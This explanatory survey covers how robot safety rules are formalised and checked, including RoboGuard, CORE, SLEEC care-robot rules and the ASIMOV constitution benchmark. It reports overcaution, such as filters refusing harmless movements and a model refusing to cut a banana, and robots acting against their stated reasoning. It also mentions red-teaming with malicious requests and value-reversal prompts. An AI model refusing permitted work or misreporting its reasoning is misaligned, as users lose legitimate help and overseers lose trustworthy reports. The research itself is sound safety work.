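RoboGuard can only write formulas about things on its map. In one trial, a user asked the real robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so no formula applied and the robot explored freely. Once the robot detected someone, the language model wrote a formula that prohibited driving to them, and RoboGuard rejected the plan. If the detector had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no such plan to reject.

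Earlier systems relied more on people to specify constraints. The Safety Chip, from Yang, Raman and colleagues' *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), translates a user's prohibitions into LTL, removes actions that would break them and explains the violations. The team tested it in VirtualHome, a simulated household, and on a real robot. Ravichandran and colleagues object that such methods need someone to list the constraints for each place by hand. They also note that LIMP, the system in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024), checks that a robot follows its user's instructions, which does not protect against a malicious user.

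### Finding unsafe areas in camera images

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, RoboGuard's successor, which needs neither a map nor a list of specific rules. The robot starts with a general guideline such as "follow pedestrian social norms". A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then describes safe and unsafe areas in the camera picture using four prepositions: "on", "near", "around" and "between". With a wet-floor sign in view, *on(floor)* is safe but *around(wet_floor_sign)* is not. For a row of traffic cones, the model uses "between" to mark the gaps as unsafe, even if the robot would fit through them.

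Other software locates the objects in the image and transfers the areas to a floor grid with 20-centimetre cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of its observations were safe. The function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, and a safety filter enforces the usual CBF condition with γ = 0.25 per second, so one metre from the edge, the robot may approach it at up to 25 centimetres per second.

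The team ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the ordinary controller steered the robot towards a hazard.

| Source of the rules | All trials successful | Hazards avoided |
|---|---|---|
| People, who supplied the correct rules | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| A language model, before it had seen the place | 55.0% | 16.6% |
| None, only obstacle avoidance | 50.0% | 0% |

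The third row best supports translating on site. When the model had no images of the place, the same instructions produced rules too general to help.

On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. The safety filter caused none of the failures, either on the real robot or in simulation. Two of the three failures in simulation happened because the vision-language model detected a hazard too late. The model needs about 4 seconds per image, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 2 metres in that time. If a new image shows that the robot is already in an unsafe area, the guarantee of forward invariance no longer applies.

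Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that at least 90 percent of journeys will avoid unsafe areas. The guarantee assumes that the robot starts with 4 metres of safe space around it and that the model detects hazards as reliably as they estimated. They based that estimate on how often the model named the right areas, but most failures on the real robot came from putting an area in the wrong place. The real robot avoided the hazard in 13 of 15 trials (87 percent), which is too few trials to confirm or refute the guarantee.

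### No cup of water above a laptop

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to propose safety rules for a robot arm. The rules cover dangers people already know about, such as carrying a cup of water over a laptop, so few households write them down. Software first combines 50 to 200 camera images into a three-dimensional map of labelled objects. It then queries GPT-4o about each mapped object in relation to whatever the arm is holding.

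For a cup of water and a laptop, the model generates three constraints. The cup must not be above the laptop, the arm must approach the laptop with caution, and the arm must not rotate the cup freely. The question includes the label "cup of water", so the model can't correct it if the cup is empty.

To turn "above" into a barrier function, the software copies the points that make up the laptop, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets. The result is a forbidden column over the laptop. The shape is a superquadric, which can be anything from an ellipsoid to a rounded box. If the column is an ellipsoid with a half-width of 20 centimetres, then on a horizontal line through its centre

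h = (x/0.2)² − 1,

where x is the gripper's distance from the centre in metres. This h is zero at the edge of the column and positive outside it.

Caution changes how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, the team let h fall at a rate of up to h² normally and a quarter of that with caution. At 30 centimetres from the column's centre, h is 1.25 and its slope is 15 per metre, so the gripper may move towards the column at up to 10 centimetres per second normally and 2.6 with caution.

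The filter adds a penalty for tilting to the optimisation instead of strictly limiting rotation, because a hard limit could leave the arm without any permitted command. So the constraint that does most to prevent spilling is the only one of the three without a guarantee. With the penalty, the gripper's median rotation speed was 75 percent lower than when the arm held a dry sponge. This doesn't show how far the cup tilted, and a cup can still spill if it tips slowly.

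In the main experiment, people steered a real arm through 40 movements for each type of filter. The table gives the share of time in which the arm violated at least one constraint, for three of the eight combinations of object and scene:

| Held object and scene | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
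| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in the other five combinations either. These results show that the filter enforces the constraints it receives. The team counted violations of the same constraints that the language model had proposed, so the results don't measure whether those constraints were right. The last column would still contain a zero if the model had omitted the laptop.

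The filter did not slow people down in a small user study on moving bottles. They completed 132 transfers an hour with it and 120 without it. In a real kitchen, it also stopped learned control programs from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove.

### Constraints on models that output movements directly

RoboGuard checks a plan made of named commands, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces no such plan because it turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A safety filter can correct each movement before the robot carries it out, but it checks only one step ahead, so the arm may come close to an obstacle before the filter intervenes. The sudden correction can then spoil the task.

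*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraint while the model is still producing the movement. The VLA, π0.5, uses flow matching to refine random numbers into a sequence of ten actions over ten rounds. After each round, a program predicts the gripper's path and calculates its clearance from each obstacle, minus a margin of 1 centimetre. At every point on the path, this value must be at least a tenth of the value at the previous point. If it isn't, the program finds the smallest change to the sequence that meets the condition, and the model continues from the corrected version.

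The team compared this with the unprotected VLA and with AEGIS, an earlier system by Hu and colleagues that corrects finished actions one at a time. All the tests were in simulation.

| | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Constrained flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Tasks completed | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
| Average number of time steps | 278 | 262 | 300 |

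Correcting the movement earlier mainly helped the robot complete more tasks. On the longest tasks, the completion rate rose from 44 percent with AEGIS to 77 percent. But the arm still hit something in about one trial in six, even though the simulator gave the program the exact position of every obstacle. The barrier function describes only the gripper, as an ellipsoid, so the arm's elbow can knock over a bottle without violating the constraint. English and colleagues add that the ellipsoid can underestimate the clearance some objects need. In one task, their method avoided collisions in 46 percent of trials, compared with 78 percent for AEGIS.

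Other researchers intervene at different points. SafeDec (anonymous, 2026) applies "constrained decoding" to models that generate an action piece by piece, as a language model generates a sentence. English and colleagues group it with AEGIS as a method that corrects finished actions, although the term "decoding" suggests an earlier intervention. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) changes the probabilities of a model's possible actions only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of compliance with a signal temporal logic formula. *Logic-VLA* (2026) gives the formula to the action model as an input. None of these methods can correct a formula that misstates the rule.

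### How often the translation is wrong

Three of the teams measured mistakes in what their language models wrote, or the effects of those mistakes:

| Translation method | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic filter, one request for all constraints | proposed constraints that were correct; required constraints that the model found | 29%; 78% |
| Semantic filter, a separate question for each constraint | same | 60%; 99% |
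| CORE | correct descriptions of safe areas; of unsafe areas | 91%; 85% |
| CORE, without written reasoning | same | 61%; 77% |
| RoboGuard, office maps only | harmful requests that succeeded | 4.3% |
| RoboGuard, without written reasoning | same | 12.8% |
| RoboGuard, without reasoning and with more random output | same | 25.7% |

All three RoboGuard rows use the same program to check plans, so the increase comes from worse formulas. Asking the model to reason before it writes a formula is therefore an easy improvement, as is asking one question at a time.

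With separate questions, the semantic filter misses almost nothing, but four in ten of its constraints are unnecessary, so the arm may refuse harmless movements. CORE's model has a more dangerous weakness, since it is worse at describing unsafe areas than safe ones. Brunke and colleagues also adjusted their questions until the answers were accurate enough on validation data, so the results may be worse for unfamiliar objects. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and CORE's model, Gemma 3, from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

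In each case, the researchers decided what counted as correct or harmful. There is no official list of household rules to compare against, and two careful people might well disagree about whether a robot may carry a cup of water over a closed laptop.

### Ways to catch a wrong translation

Brunke and colleagues ask the model each question about spatial relationships several times and take the majority answer. This reduces random errors but makes a consistent misunderstanding more likely to prevail. If each answer is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94 percent of the time. If the model misunderstands a question and each answer is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time.

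Another option is to train a second model to recognise the first one's mistakes. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot plans written as short programs. A language model judges whether a plan complies with a rule in plain English and gives a reason. A small neural network then estimates from the plan and the reason whether that judgement is correct. If the network classifies the judgement as wrong, RepV reverses it. The team trained the network on 400 examples for which a model checker had found the right answer using hand-written formulas. RepV was right at least 95 percent of the time for a simulated car and a wheeled robot, and at least 90 percent of the time for a four-legged robot and a drone, which were not in the training data.

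With RepV, nobody has to write a formula for each new rule, but an answer still counts as correct only if it agrees with a hand-written formula. In the published example, the rule is to always avoid pedestrians, and the language model rated a plan as only partially compliant. RepV gave a 97.1 percent probability that this rating was wrong, and the model checker also found it wrong. However, the checker used a formula for yielding to pedestrians, which requires the robot to send no speed command in the step after it detects a pedestrian. A robot that stops directly in a pedestrian's path satisfies this formula, but many people would not call that avoiding the pedestrian.

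The printed formula also lacks brackets. By the usual convention, "always" then applies only to the pedestrian's presence, so stopping is required only if a pedestrian is there at every moment. The software presumably used the intended version.

In RepV's results, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues call a plan "safe" when the language model and the model checker agree on whether it follows the rules. Even a plan to drive into a pedestrian is "safe" in this sense if both correctly find that it breaks a rule.

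People can also read the formulas. RoboGuard makes this easier by giving a reason with each formula, so a reviewer can compare them and notice that "immediately" has turned into "eventually". But the model may write new formulas whenever the map changes, and CORE produces new constraints every few seconds, so nobody could approve each one before the robot moves.

Reviewers could more realistically check the parts that stay the same, such as RoboGuard's templates, the definitions of CORE's four words, and the semantic filter's shapes for its 12 spatial relationships. Running the four doorway plans through RoboGuard's template would take a few minutes and show that the rule lets a robot stay in the exit. Correcting the template once would then fix the rule for every doorway in every building.

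## A care robot's rules on consent, privacy and help

The rules that language models wrote for homes and offices mostly limit where a robot may go and what it may carry. A robot that helps a frail person get dressed also needs rules on when to ask permission, when to protect someone's privacy, and when to call for help against their wishes. A group centred on the University of York in England has made the most developed attempt to formalise such duties, which it calls SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that a SLEEC rule sets how a robot must respond in particular circumstances, not what its goals are.

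### Adding one "unless" at a time

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) begins with broad principles such as respect for autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. A robot cannot detect respect for autonomy, so the team uses a more concrete proxy, consent, which the robot's voice recognition can pick up. The team then writes a simple rule for each of the robot's capabilities, asks users, carers, lawyers and ethicists what could go wrong with it, and adds an "unless" clause for each problem.

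Their example is a robot that dresses people at home and can also open the curtains:

| Rule | Better for | Worse for |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains when the user asks | autonomy | privacy |
| … unless the user is undressed, then refuse and say why | privacy, explainability | autonomy, psychological health |
| … unless the user is highly distressed, then open them | autonomy, psychological health | privacy |

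The exceptions work like those in defeasible logic, and the last one that applies takes precedence. Each clause records a decision that a vaguer rule would have left to a programmer. Under the last row, for instance, a very upset person's wish to have the curtains open outweighs their privacy. A carer who disagrees can point to that clause and propose another. Townsend and colleagues do not expect everyone to agree, but they argue that the process is still useful if it shows exactly what people disagree about.

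### The fall rule in formal notation

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, gave the rules a formal notation so that a program can check them. Their version of the dressing robot also watches for falls, using a smartwatch and cameras:

when *UserFallen* then *SupportCalled* within 1 minutes
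unless not *assentToSupportCalls*
unless *emergency*

Capitalized names refer to events, which happen at a particular moment. Lowercase names refer to measures, which the robot can look up whenever it needs them. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a level on a scale.

The meaning of each rule comes from tock-CSP, a formal language that describes a system by the sequences of events it allows. An event called "tock" marks each passing second. The fall rule allows anything until *UserFallen* occurs, and then the robot immediately reads both measures. If neither exception applies, at most 60 tocks may pass before *SupportCalled*. After that, the rule again allows anything until the next fall.

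Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent to call support unless there is an emergency. The printed rule has a different effect, because in this notation an exception without a "then" cancels the duty and puts nothing in its place:

| User assents | Emergency | Intended meaning | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | call within a minute | call within a minute |
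| no | no | no duty to call | no duty to call |
| yes | yes | call | no duty to call |
| no | yes | call | no duty to call |

A robot that never called anyone in an emergency would therefore obey the rule. The formal curtain rule in the same paper doesn't have this problem because it repeats the required response after its last exception. Adding "then *SupportCalled* within 1 minutes" after *emergency* would fix the fall rule. The rule still had this omission when the team checked the robot's control software against it, and the software passed.

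The rule also allows the robot to call even if the user says no, because a refusal only removes the requirement to call.

### Four automated checks

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter rule for falls for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook. If the user does not assent, the robot must not call emergency support for four minutes. A second rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The paper describes automated checks for four kinds of defect and demonstrates two of these checks on the rules.

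Two rules conflict if events can lead to a point where no next step satisfies both. A model checker looks for such a point by running the two rules in parallel. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the end of the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the end of the fourth.

A rule is redundant if another rule already forbids everything it forbids. For example, a duty to call within ten minutes of a smoke alarm adds nothing to a duty to call within two.

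The other two checks, for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, examine the whole set of rules at once. They come from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024). For these checks, people must also list what the robot must never do and what it must remain able to do. The rules are insufficient if they permit something on the first list, and over-restrictive if they prevent something on the second.

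The last check exposed a serious defect in ALMI's fall rule. An unconscious person can't assent, so *humanAssents* is false and the robot must not call for four minutes. Even after that, nothing in the rule requires it to call. Calinescu and colleagues repaired this defect and the conflict with the fire rule together:

| Part of the fall rule | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | *HumanOnFloor* | *HumanOnFloor* |
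| Normal response | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Exception | user does not assent | user does not assent but is responsive |
| Response in that case | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |

The new measure, *userResponsive*, means that the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

To make room for the fire rule, the repair makes every refusal binding for only one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. It also leaves a conflict if the alarm comes first. Suppose the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds into the robot's two-minute limit for calling. The robot must call within 30 seconds, but the fall rule now forbids calling for 60. The robot could avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, but the fire rule doesn't require that. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm a higher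 priority in their description of the running robot, which would resolve the conflict, but neither rule includes this priority.

The rules have another gap when someone refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later. In the notation, the robot reads the measures when the person falls, and the rule ends with the one-minute ban. The robot then has no duty to call unless the software reports a new *HumanOnFloor* event.

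### What the experts wrote and the checks found

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts to write rules for two robots, the dressing robot and a firefighting drone. Four of the experts worked in ethics, law or psychology, most of them in more than one of these fields, and the fifth was an engineer. None was a clinician. The researchers added some rules of their own and ran the checks for conflicts and redundancy:

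| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicts | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repairs | 9 | 16 |

The experts confirmed that every reported defect was real. This is good evidence that the program gives few false alarms, but weaker evidence that it reveals moral disagreements. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. Most of the drone's redundancies arose because several experts had written similar rules. Removing such duplicates is useful, but it did not require the experts to settle an ethical question.

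The team also checked models of the robots' control software against the rules for each robot. The drone's model broke one of its two rules, and the dressing robot's broke one of its five. The dressing robot's failure shows how a harmless-looking rule can delay help. If the robot has to abandon dressing, the rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt. If the user doesn't agree in that time, the robot must call support, provided the user assents. The formal version also forbids any call during the two minutes. But the control software had to complete a call within one minute of a fall, so it broke the rule whenever a user fell and dressing stopped at about the same time.

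The consistency check had found no conflict between the dressing rule and the fall rule. Two rules pass the check if some event other than the passing of time can still happen, and the user could always agree to try again. But the robot can't make someone on the floor agree to get dressed. A domain expert decided that one minute was too strict, so the team relaxed the deadline in the software. The printed fall rule has the same one-minute limit, so it would have to change too. An exception for falls in the dressing rule would have let the robot call for help sooner.

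Checking all 21 rules for the dressing robot took less than 40 minutes, which is acceptable during development. When every deadline was eight times as long, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours, because each extra second adds combinations of measures to examine.

All these checks concern written rules and models of software. The ALMI project built its prototype on a real TIAGo robot, and a demonstration video shows it helping with cooking and responding to a simulated fall, but Calinescu and colleagues do not report testing whether the robot obeys the SLEEC rules. The method therefore lacks the kind of evidence available for the semantic filter for robot arms, which researchers tested by counting violations while people steered a real machine.

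### Help with writing and repairing rules

The five experts found the notation intuitive, but they had to change some of their rules to fit it. They had to replace "in a few minutes" with a specific number. They also had to put a time limit on any ban on an event, because a ban without one would disable that capability permanently. A rule such as "never film the user undressed" therefore has to become a ban that starts when some event occurs and ends after a set time.

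*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes another study, in which people had more trouble. Two engineers and six specialists, one each from law, medicine, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis, used an early version of the tool for checking whole sets of rules. They found writing rules difficult and slow. The program did not point out simple mistakes, such as an event that nobody had defined, so they often had to guess what was wrong. This works against the method's main purpose, because looking for missing definitions takes up time that specialists such as lawyers could spend discussing issues like consent.

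The results of these checks can be hard to understand because a model checker reports a conflict as a sequence of events. For the drone, one report listed a low battery, a temperature reading of 20 degrees, 13 tocks, an alarm and another 47 tocks. The reader has to work out that one rule now requires the drone to fly home while another forbids it. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) use a language model to explain such sequences in ordinary language. The model checker still finds the conflict, so a poor explanation may confuse the experts but can't prevent the conflict from being reported.

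Language models can also supply facts that experts may leave out because they seem too obvious, such as that an unconscious person can't assent. A logic program can't use such a fact unless somebody enters it. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) have a model propose such relations between capabilities and pass them to the consistency checks. They report that this worked in a range of real-world case studies. Mistakes are more dangerous here than in an explanation, because the checks rely on the proposed relations. For example, if the model assumed that silence means assent, the checks could miss the defect in ALMI's fall rule.

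### Measuring distress and consent

The notation makes exceptions explicit, but each one depends on a measure that somebody else has to build. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest inferring distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. In their formal curtain rule, the robot must open the curtains if distress is above "medium", but the rule doesn't set the heart rate or voice volume that counts as "high". An engineer decides this when building the detector, possibly long after the ethicists have finished their work. The detector also raises a privacy problem, and Townsend and colleagues add a rule that the robot must tell the user when it uses emotion recognition.

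In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. A user might be distressed to degree 0.6, rather than either distressed or not. This better fits the everyday meaning of "distressed", and it lets a program weigh strong distress against a slight loss of privacy. But if the robot can only open the curtains or leave them closed, someone still has to choose the threshold at which it opens them.

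Townsend and colleagues added the exception for distress because a refusal might upset the user. But the formal rule depends on the user's distress when they make the request, before the robot has refused. A user who becomes upset because of the refusal has to ask again before the exception applies.

Consent has a similar problem. Getir Yaman and colleagues define a measure as a question whose answer is always available immediately, but a person who has just fallen may need half a minute to reply, so the robot has to use a default value until then. A default of "does not assent" treats a slow answer as a refusal, while a default of "assents" may lead the robot to call an ambulance for someone who was about to say no. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, which is that consent may last for days or weeks while a robot updates its readings many times a second, so the designer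 has to decide how often to ask again.

### Knowing when to stop adding exceptions

Townsend and colleagues accept that they can never be sure they have found every exception. They argue that a complete rule would be too long to learn or use, and that what matters is a process for adding exceptions as people discover them. In practice, they would stop when another round of discussion no longer increases anyone's confidence in the rule.

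That is a reasonable way to run a meeting, but people can feel confident and still have missed problems. They may stop finding them because they have run out of ideas, or because nobody in the room has lain on a floor unable to speak. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria as an open problem. The automated checks help only partly, because they can test for an undesirable outcome only after someone has described it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates the rules into ordinary logic so that widely available programs can process them, says that the whole system still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

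ALMI's repaired fall rule needs another exception. The robot respects a refusal from anyone who responds, including someone who has hit their head and insists that they are fine. An exception for people who cannot judge their own condition would cover this case, but the robot would have to assess the person's judgement, which is much harder than checking whether they answer. Calinescu and colleagues say that developers should cancel a robot if they cannot give it an ability that its rules require, and they count cancellation as a good outcome. By that standard, ALMI's developers would have to consider whether a robot that can't tell a clear-headed refusal from a confused one should be used in the home of a person with a cognitive impairment.

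## Robot rules left in plain language

ALMI could not treat an unconscious person differently from one who refuses help until someone had built a detector for *userResponsive*. An engineer can skip that step by giving a vision-language model a camera image and the rule in English, then asking whether the robot's next action would break the rule. Roboticists did not have this option in 2009, when they explained why they couldn't build in Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which bans harming people: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this answer in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and argue that language models have made it out of date. The effect of English rules still depends on how often the model judges an action correctly.

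### From handwritten rules to generated ones

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, used a language model to choose tasks for robots. The model checked its plans against a "robot constitution", a list of plain-language rules in its prompt. People wrote these rules by hand to cover safety and what the robot's body could do. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, thought such a list would miss too many rare dangers, so they had models generate the rules.

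The process starts from an ordinary picture of a home or office. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it. The vision-language model then generates several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. For example, sawing the leg off a table is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. For each bad instruction, the model writes a rule that would have prevented it, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

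This produces far too many rules for a prompt. A program adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule causes no ethical conflict. In a further stage, called "auto-amending", a model generates a situation in which following a rule would be wrong and rewrites the rule to allow for it. For instance, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. The SLEEC experts added their "unless" clauses in much the same way, but here a model produces both the objections and the revisions.

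### How the ASIMOV benchmark scores a judgement

The generated situations also became test questions in the ASIMOV benchmark. Other questions come from reports of injuries treated in about 100 US emergency departments. A model turns each report into a scene just before the accident, such as someone slicing carrots on a mandoline, and adds an instruction such as "Forget to use the guard". A third group contains ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

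People labelled 1,140 instructions as desirable or undesirable. The model classifies each instruction by whether it is undesirable or, when given a constitution, by whether it violates the constitution. The score is the percentage of instructions on which the model's answer matches the human label.

Sermanet and colleagues ran each test twice. In the second run, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. This imitates a compromised model and shows how much of the guidance comes from the written rules. The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2024:

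| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

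The paper's headline figure of 84.3 percent is the average in the last row. It is 26 points higher than the 58.6 percent for no constitution, but the gain in normal use is only 4 points. Most of the difference comes from the reversed run, in which a model without a constitution has only the instruction to answer wrongly to follow. The team also compared 339 constitutions, and choosing the best of so many on the same questions tends to overstate how well it performs.

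General rules work well as long as the model's judgement is sound. The "Good Person" constitution has the highest normal score in the published results and is one three-hundredth as long as the overall winner. Specific rules work better when the model's values are reversed, because a model can follow a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without any view about what is good. A manufacturer might therefore prefer a short constitution if it trusts its model but worries about unusual situations, and a long one if it worries about hackers.

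Amending the rules did not always help. Five rounds of amendments raised the average for one set of 32 rules from 68.7 to 80.6 percent, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 percent.

### Newer tests and newer models

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and tests of whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body. Three of the leading models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, named the most likely injury in a text scenario 92.3 percent of the time on average, but the top score was 74 percent when they had to work out how a given action would change the risk. Accuracy in recognising risks was lower on videos than on text, by 40 points for GPT-5 and 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1.

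In the hardest test, a model received a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to the objects the robot could handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 further examples, in which it had to list every object and check each one against the rule. After this training, it broke the rule less often than any of the major models.

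Scores have since risen sharply. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a separate vision-language-action model (VLA). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call it the company's safest model. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post from a company that sells AI customer-service agents, reproduces the figures from Google's chart:

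| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity test (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The older robotics model, released only in April 2026, did worse than both general-purpose models, so a model sold for robots isn't necessarily the safer judge.

Google DeepMind also launched a third version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that gives orders to a VLA. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when someone comes too close, withhold tasks the VLA is unlikely to complete, and ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous. The launch posts give no scores for it. *ARC* (2026), a paper that promotes its own system for certifying robots, argues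 that even a good score would not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

All these scores measure agreement with people on questions where people agree with each other. For ASIMOV-2.0, five raters answered each injury question, and the team removed questions on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the scores more reliable but excludes some of the situations in which a household would most want to know what the robot will do.

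### Does good judgement lead to safe movement?

A model can answer a question about a knife correctly and still control a robot that cuts someone. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish bad plans from good plans that are badly executed, such as when a robot picks up a bag of crisps as intended but crushes them. They also describe robots whose actions contradict their stated reasoning, which makes that reasoning useless to a supervisor.

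In simulation, robots often break safety rules even when they complete their tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench*, as summarised in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), applied temporal-logic checks to simulated robots. Control programs that completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. In another set of simulated tasks, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. The same paper mentions a trial in which a leading model directly controlled a real robot's gripper. The researchers stopped the trial after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

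Google's own results suggest how much performance drops when a plan is turned into movement. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 74.0 percent when it directed a person operating the robot by remote control, but 60.0 percent when it directed a VLA on a real robot. The person presumably corrected vague instructions and poor grasps. But these figures measure task performance, and safety may not drop by the same amount.

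None of these studies directly tests whether a model's safety judgments match how it controls a robot. That would require asking a model whether an action is safe, letting the same model control the robot in that situation, and counting how often the movement contradicts the answer. Until someone does this, buyers can use an ASIMOV score to judge how well a model can advise a robot, but not how safely it would control one.

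### The same rule as text and as a formula

"Never leave the stove on unattended" is a rule that most households would accept. As a formula it might be

always ( *stove_on* → *robot_in_kitchen* or *adult_in_kitchen* ).

A constraint that keeps the robot in the kitchen while the stove is on lets it mop the floor while a pan burns behind it. The constraint also forbids the robot from stepping out for ten seconds to stop a toddler at the top of the stairs, and it doesn't apply to a hot iron. A model given the rule in English could get all three cases right. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini objected and proposed turning the stove off first, citing a general rule about fire and electrical hazards that would cover the iron too. But broad wording also leads to odd refusals. In a live demonstration, the model would not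 let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

A computer can check the formula hundreds of times a second, but CORE's vision-language model needed about 4 seconds per image. Utomo reports that the streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts at most one image a second. At one image a second, a robot can monitor a stove, but it is too slow to respond to a person walking towards a moving arm, because the person covers 1.6 metres between images.

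Anyone in the house can read the English rule. Few people can read the formula, but those who can are able to work out the exact verdict from the sensor record. The English rule does not settle the verdict, because the model still has to interpret it. The model can give a reason and cite the rule it applied, but Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot may do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. The constitution with the best average is about 50,000 words long, so a person would need more than three hours to read it.

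The formula also returns the same verdict whenever its inputs are the same, while a language model may not, since it usually generates words partly at random. The model that applies the rules can also be withdrawn. Google scheduled Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 for shutdown at the end of August 2026, about four months after its release, according to Utomo. A manufacturer that had tested its household rules on that model would have had to test them again on another, even if the rules hadn't changed.

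### What an error rate means over a day

Suppose a household robot proposes 2,000 actions a day, two of which are dangerous, and a model judges whether each action is safe. For simplicity, assume the model is equally accurate on safe and dangerous actions.

| Accuracy | Harmless actions refused per day | Dangerous action allowed once every | Dangerous actions allowed per day by 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
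| 87.7% | 246 | 4 days | 2,460 |
| 97.9% | 42 | 24 days | 420 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 500 days | 20 |

The first two rates are the normal score of the 128-rule constitution and the instruction-following score of Gemini Robotics ER 2. Benchmark questions are harder than most household actions, so a robot would probably make fewer wrong refusals in practice. But at 97.9 percent, about 95 percent of refusals would be mistakes, and an owner who overrides 42 wrong refusals a day will soon override the two correct ones too.

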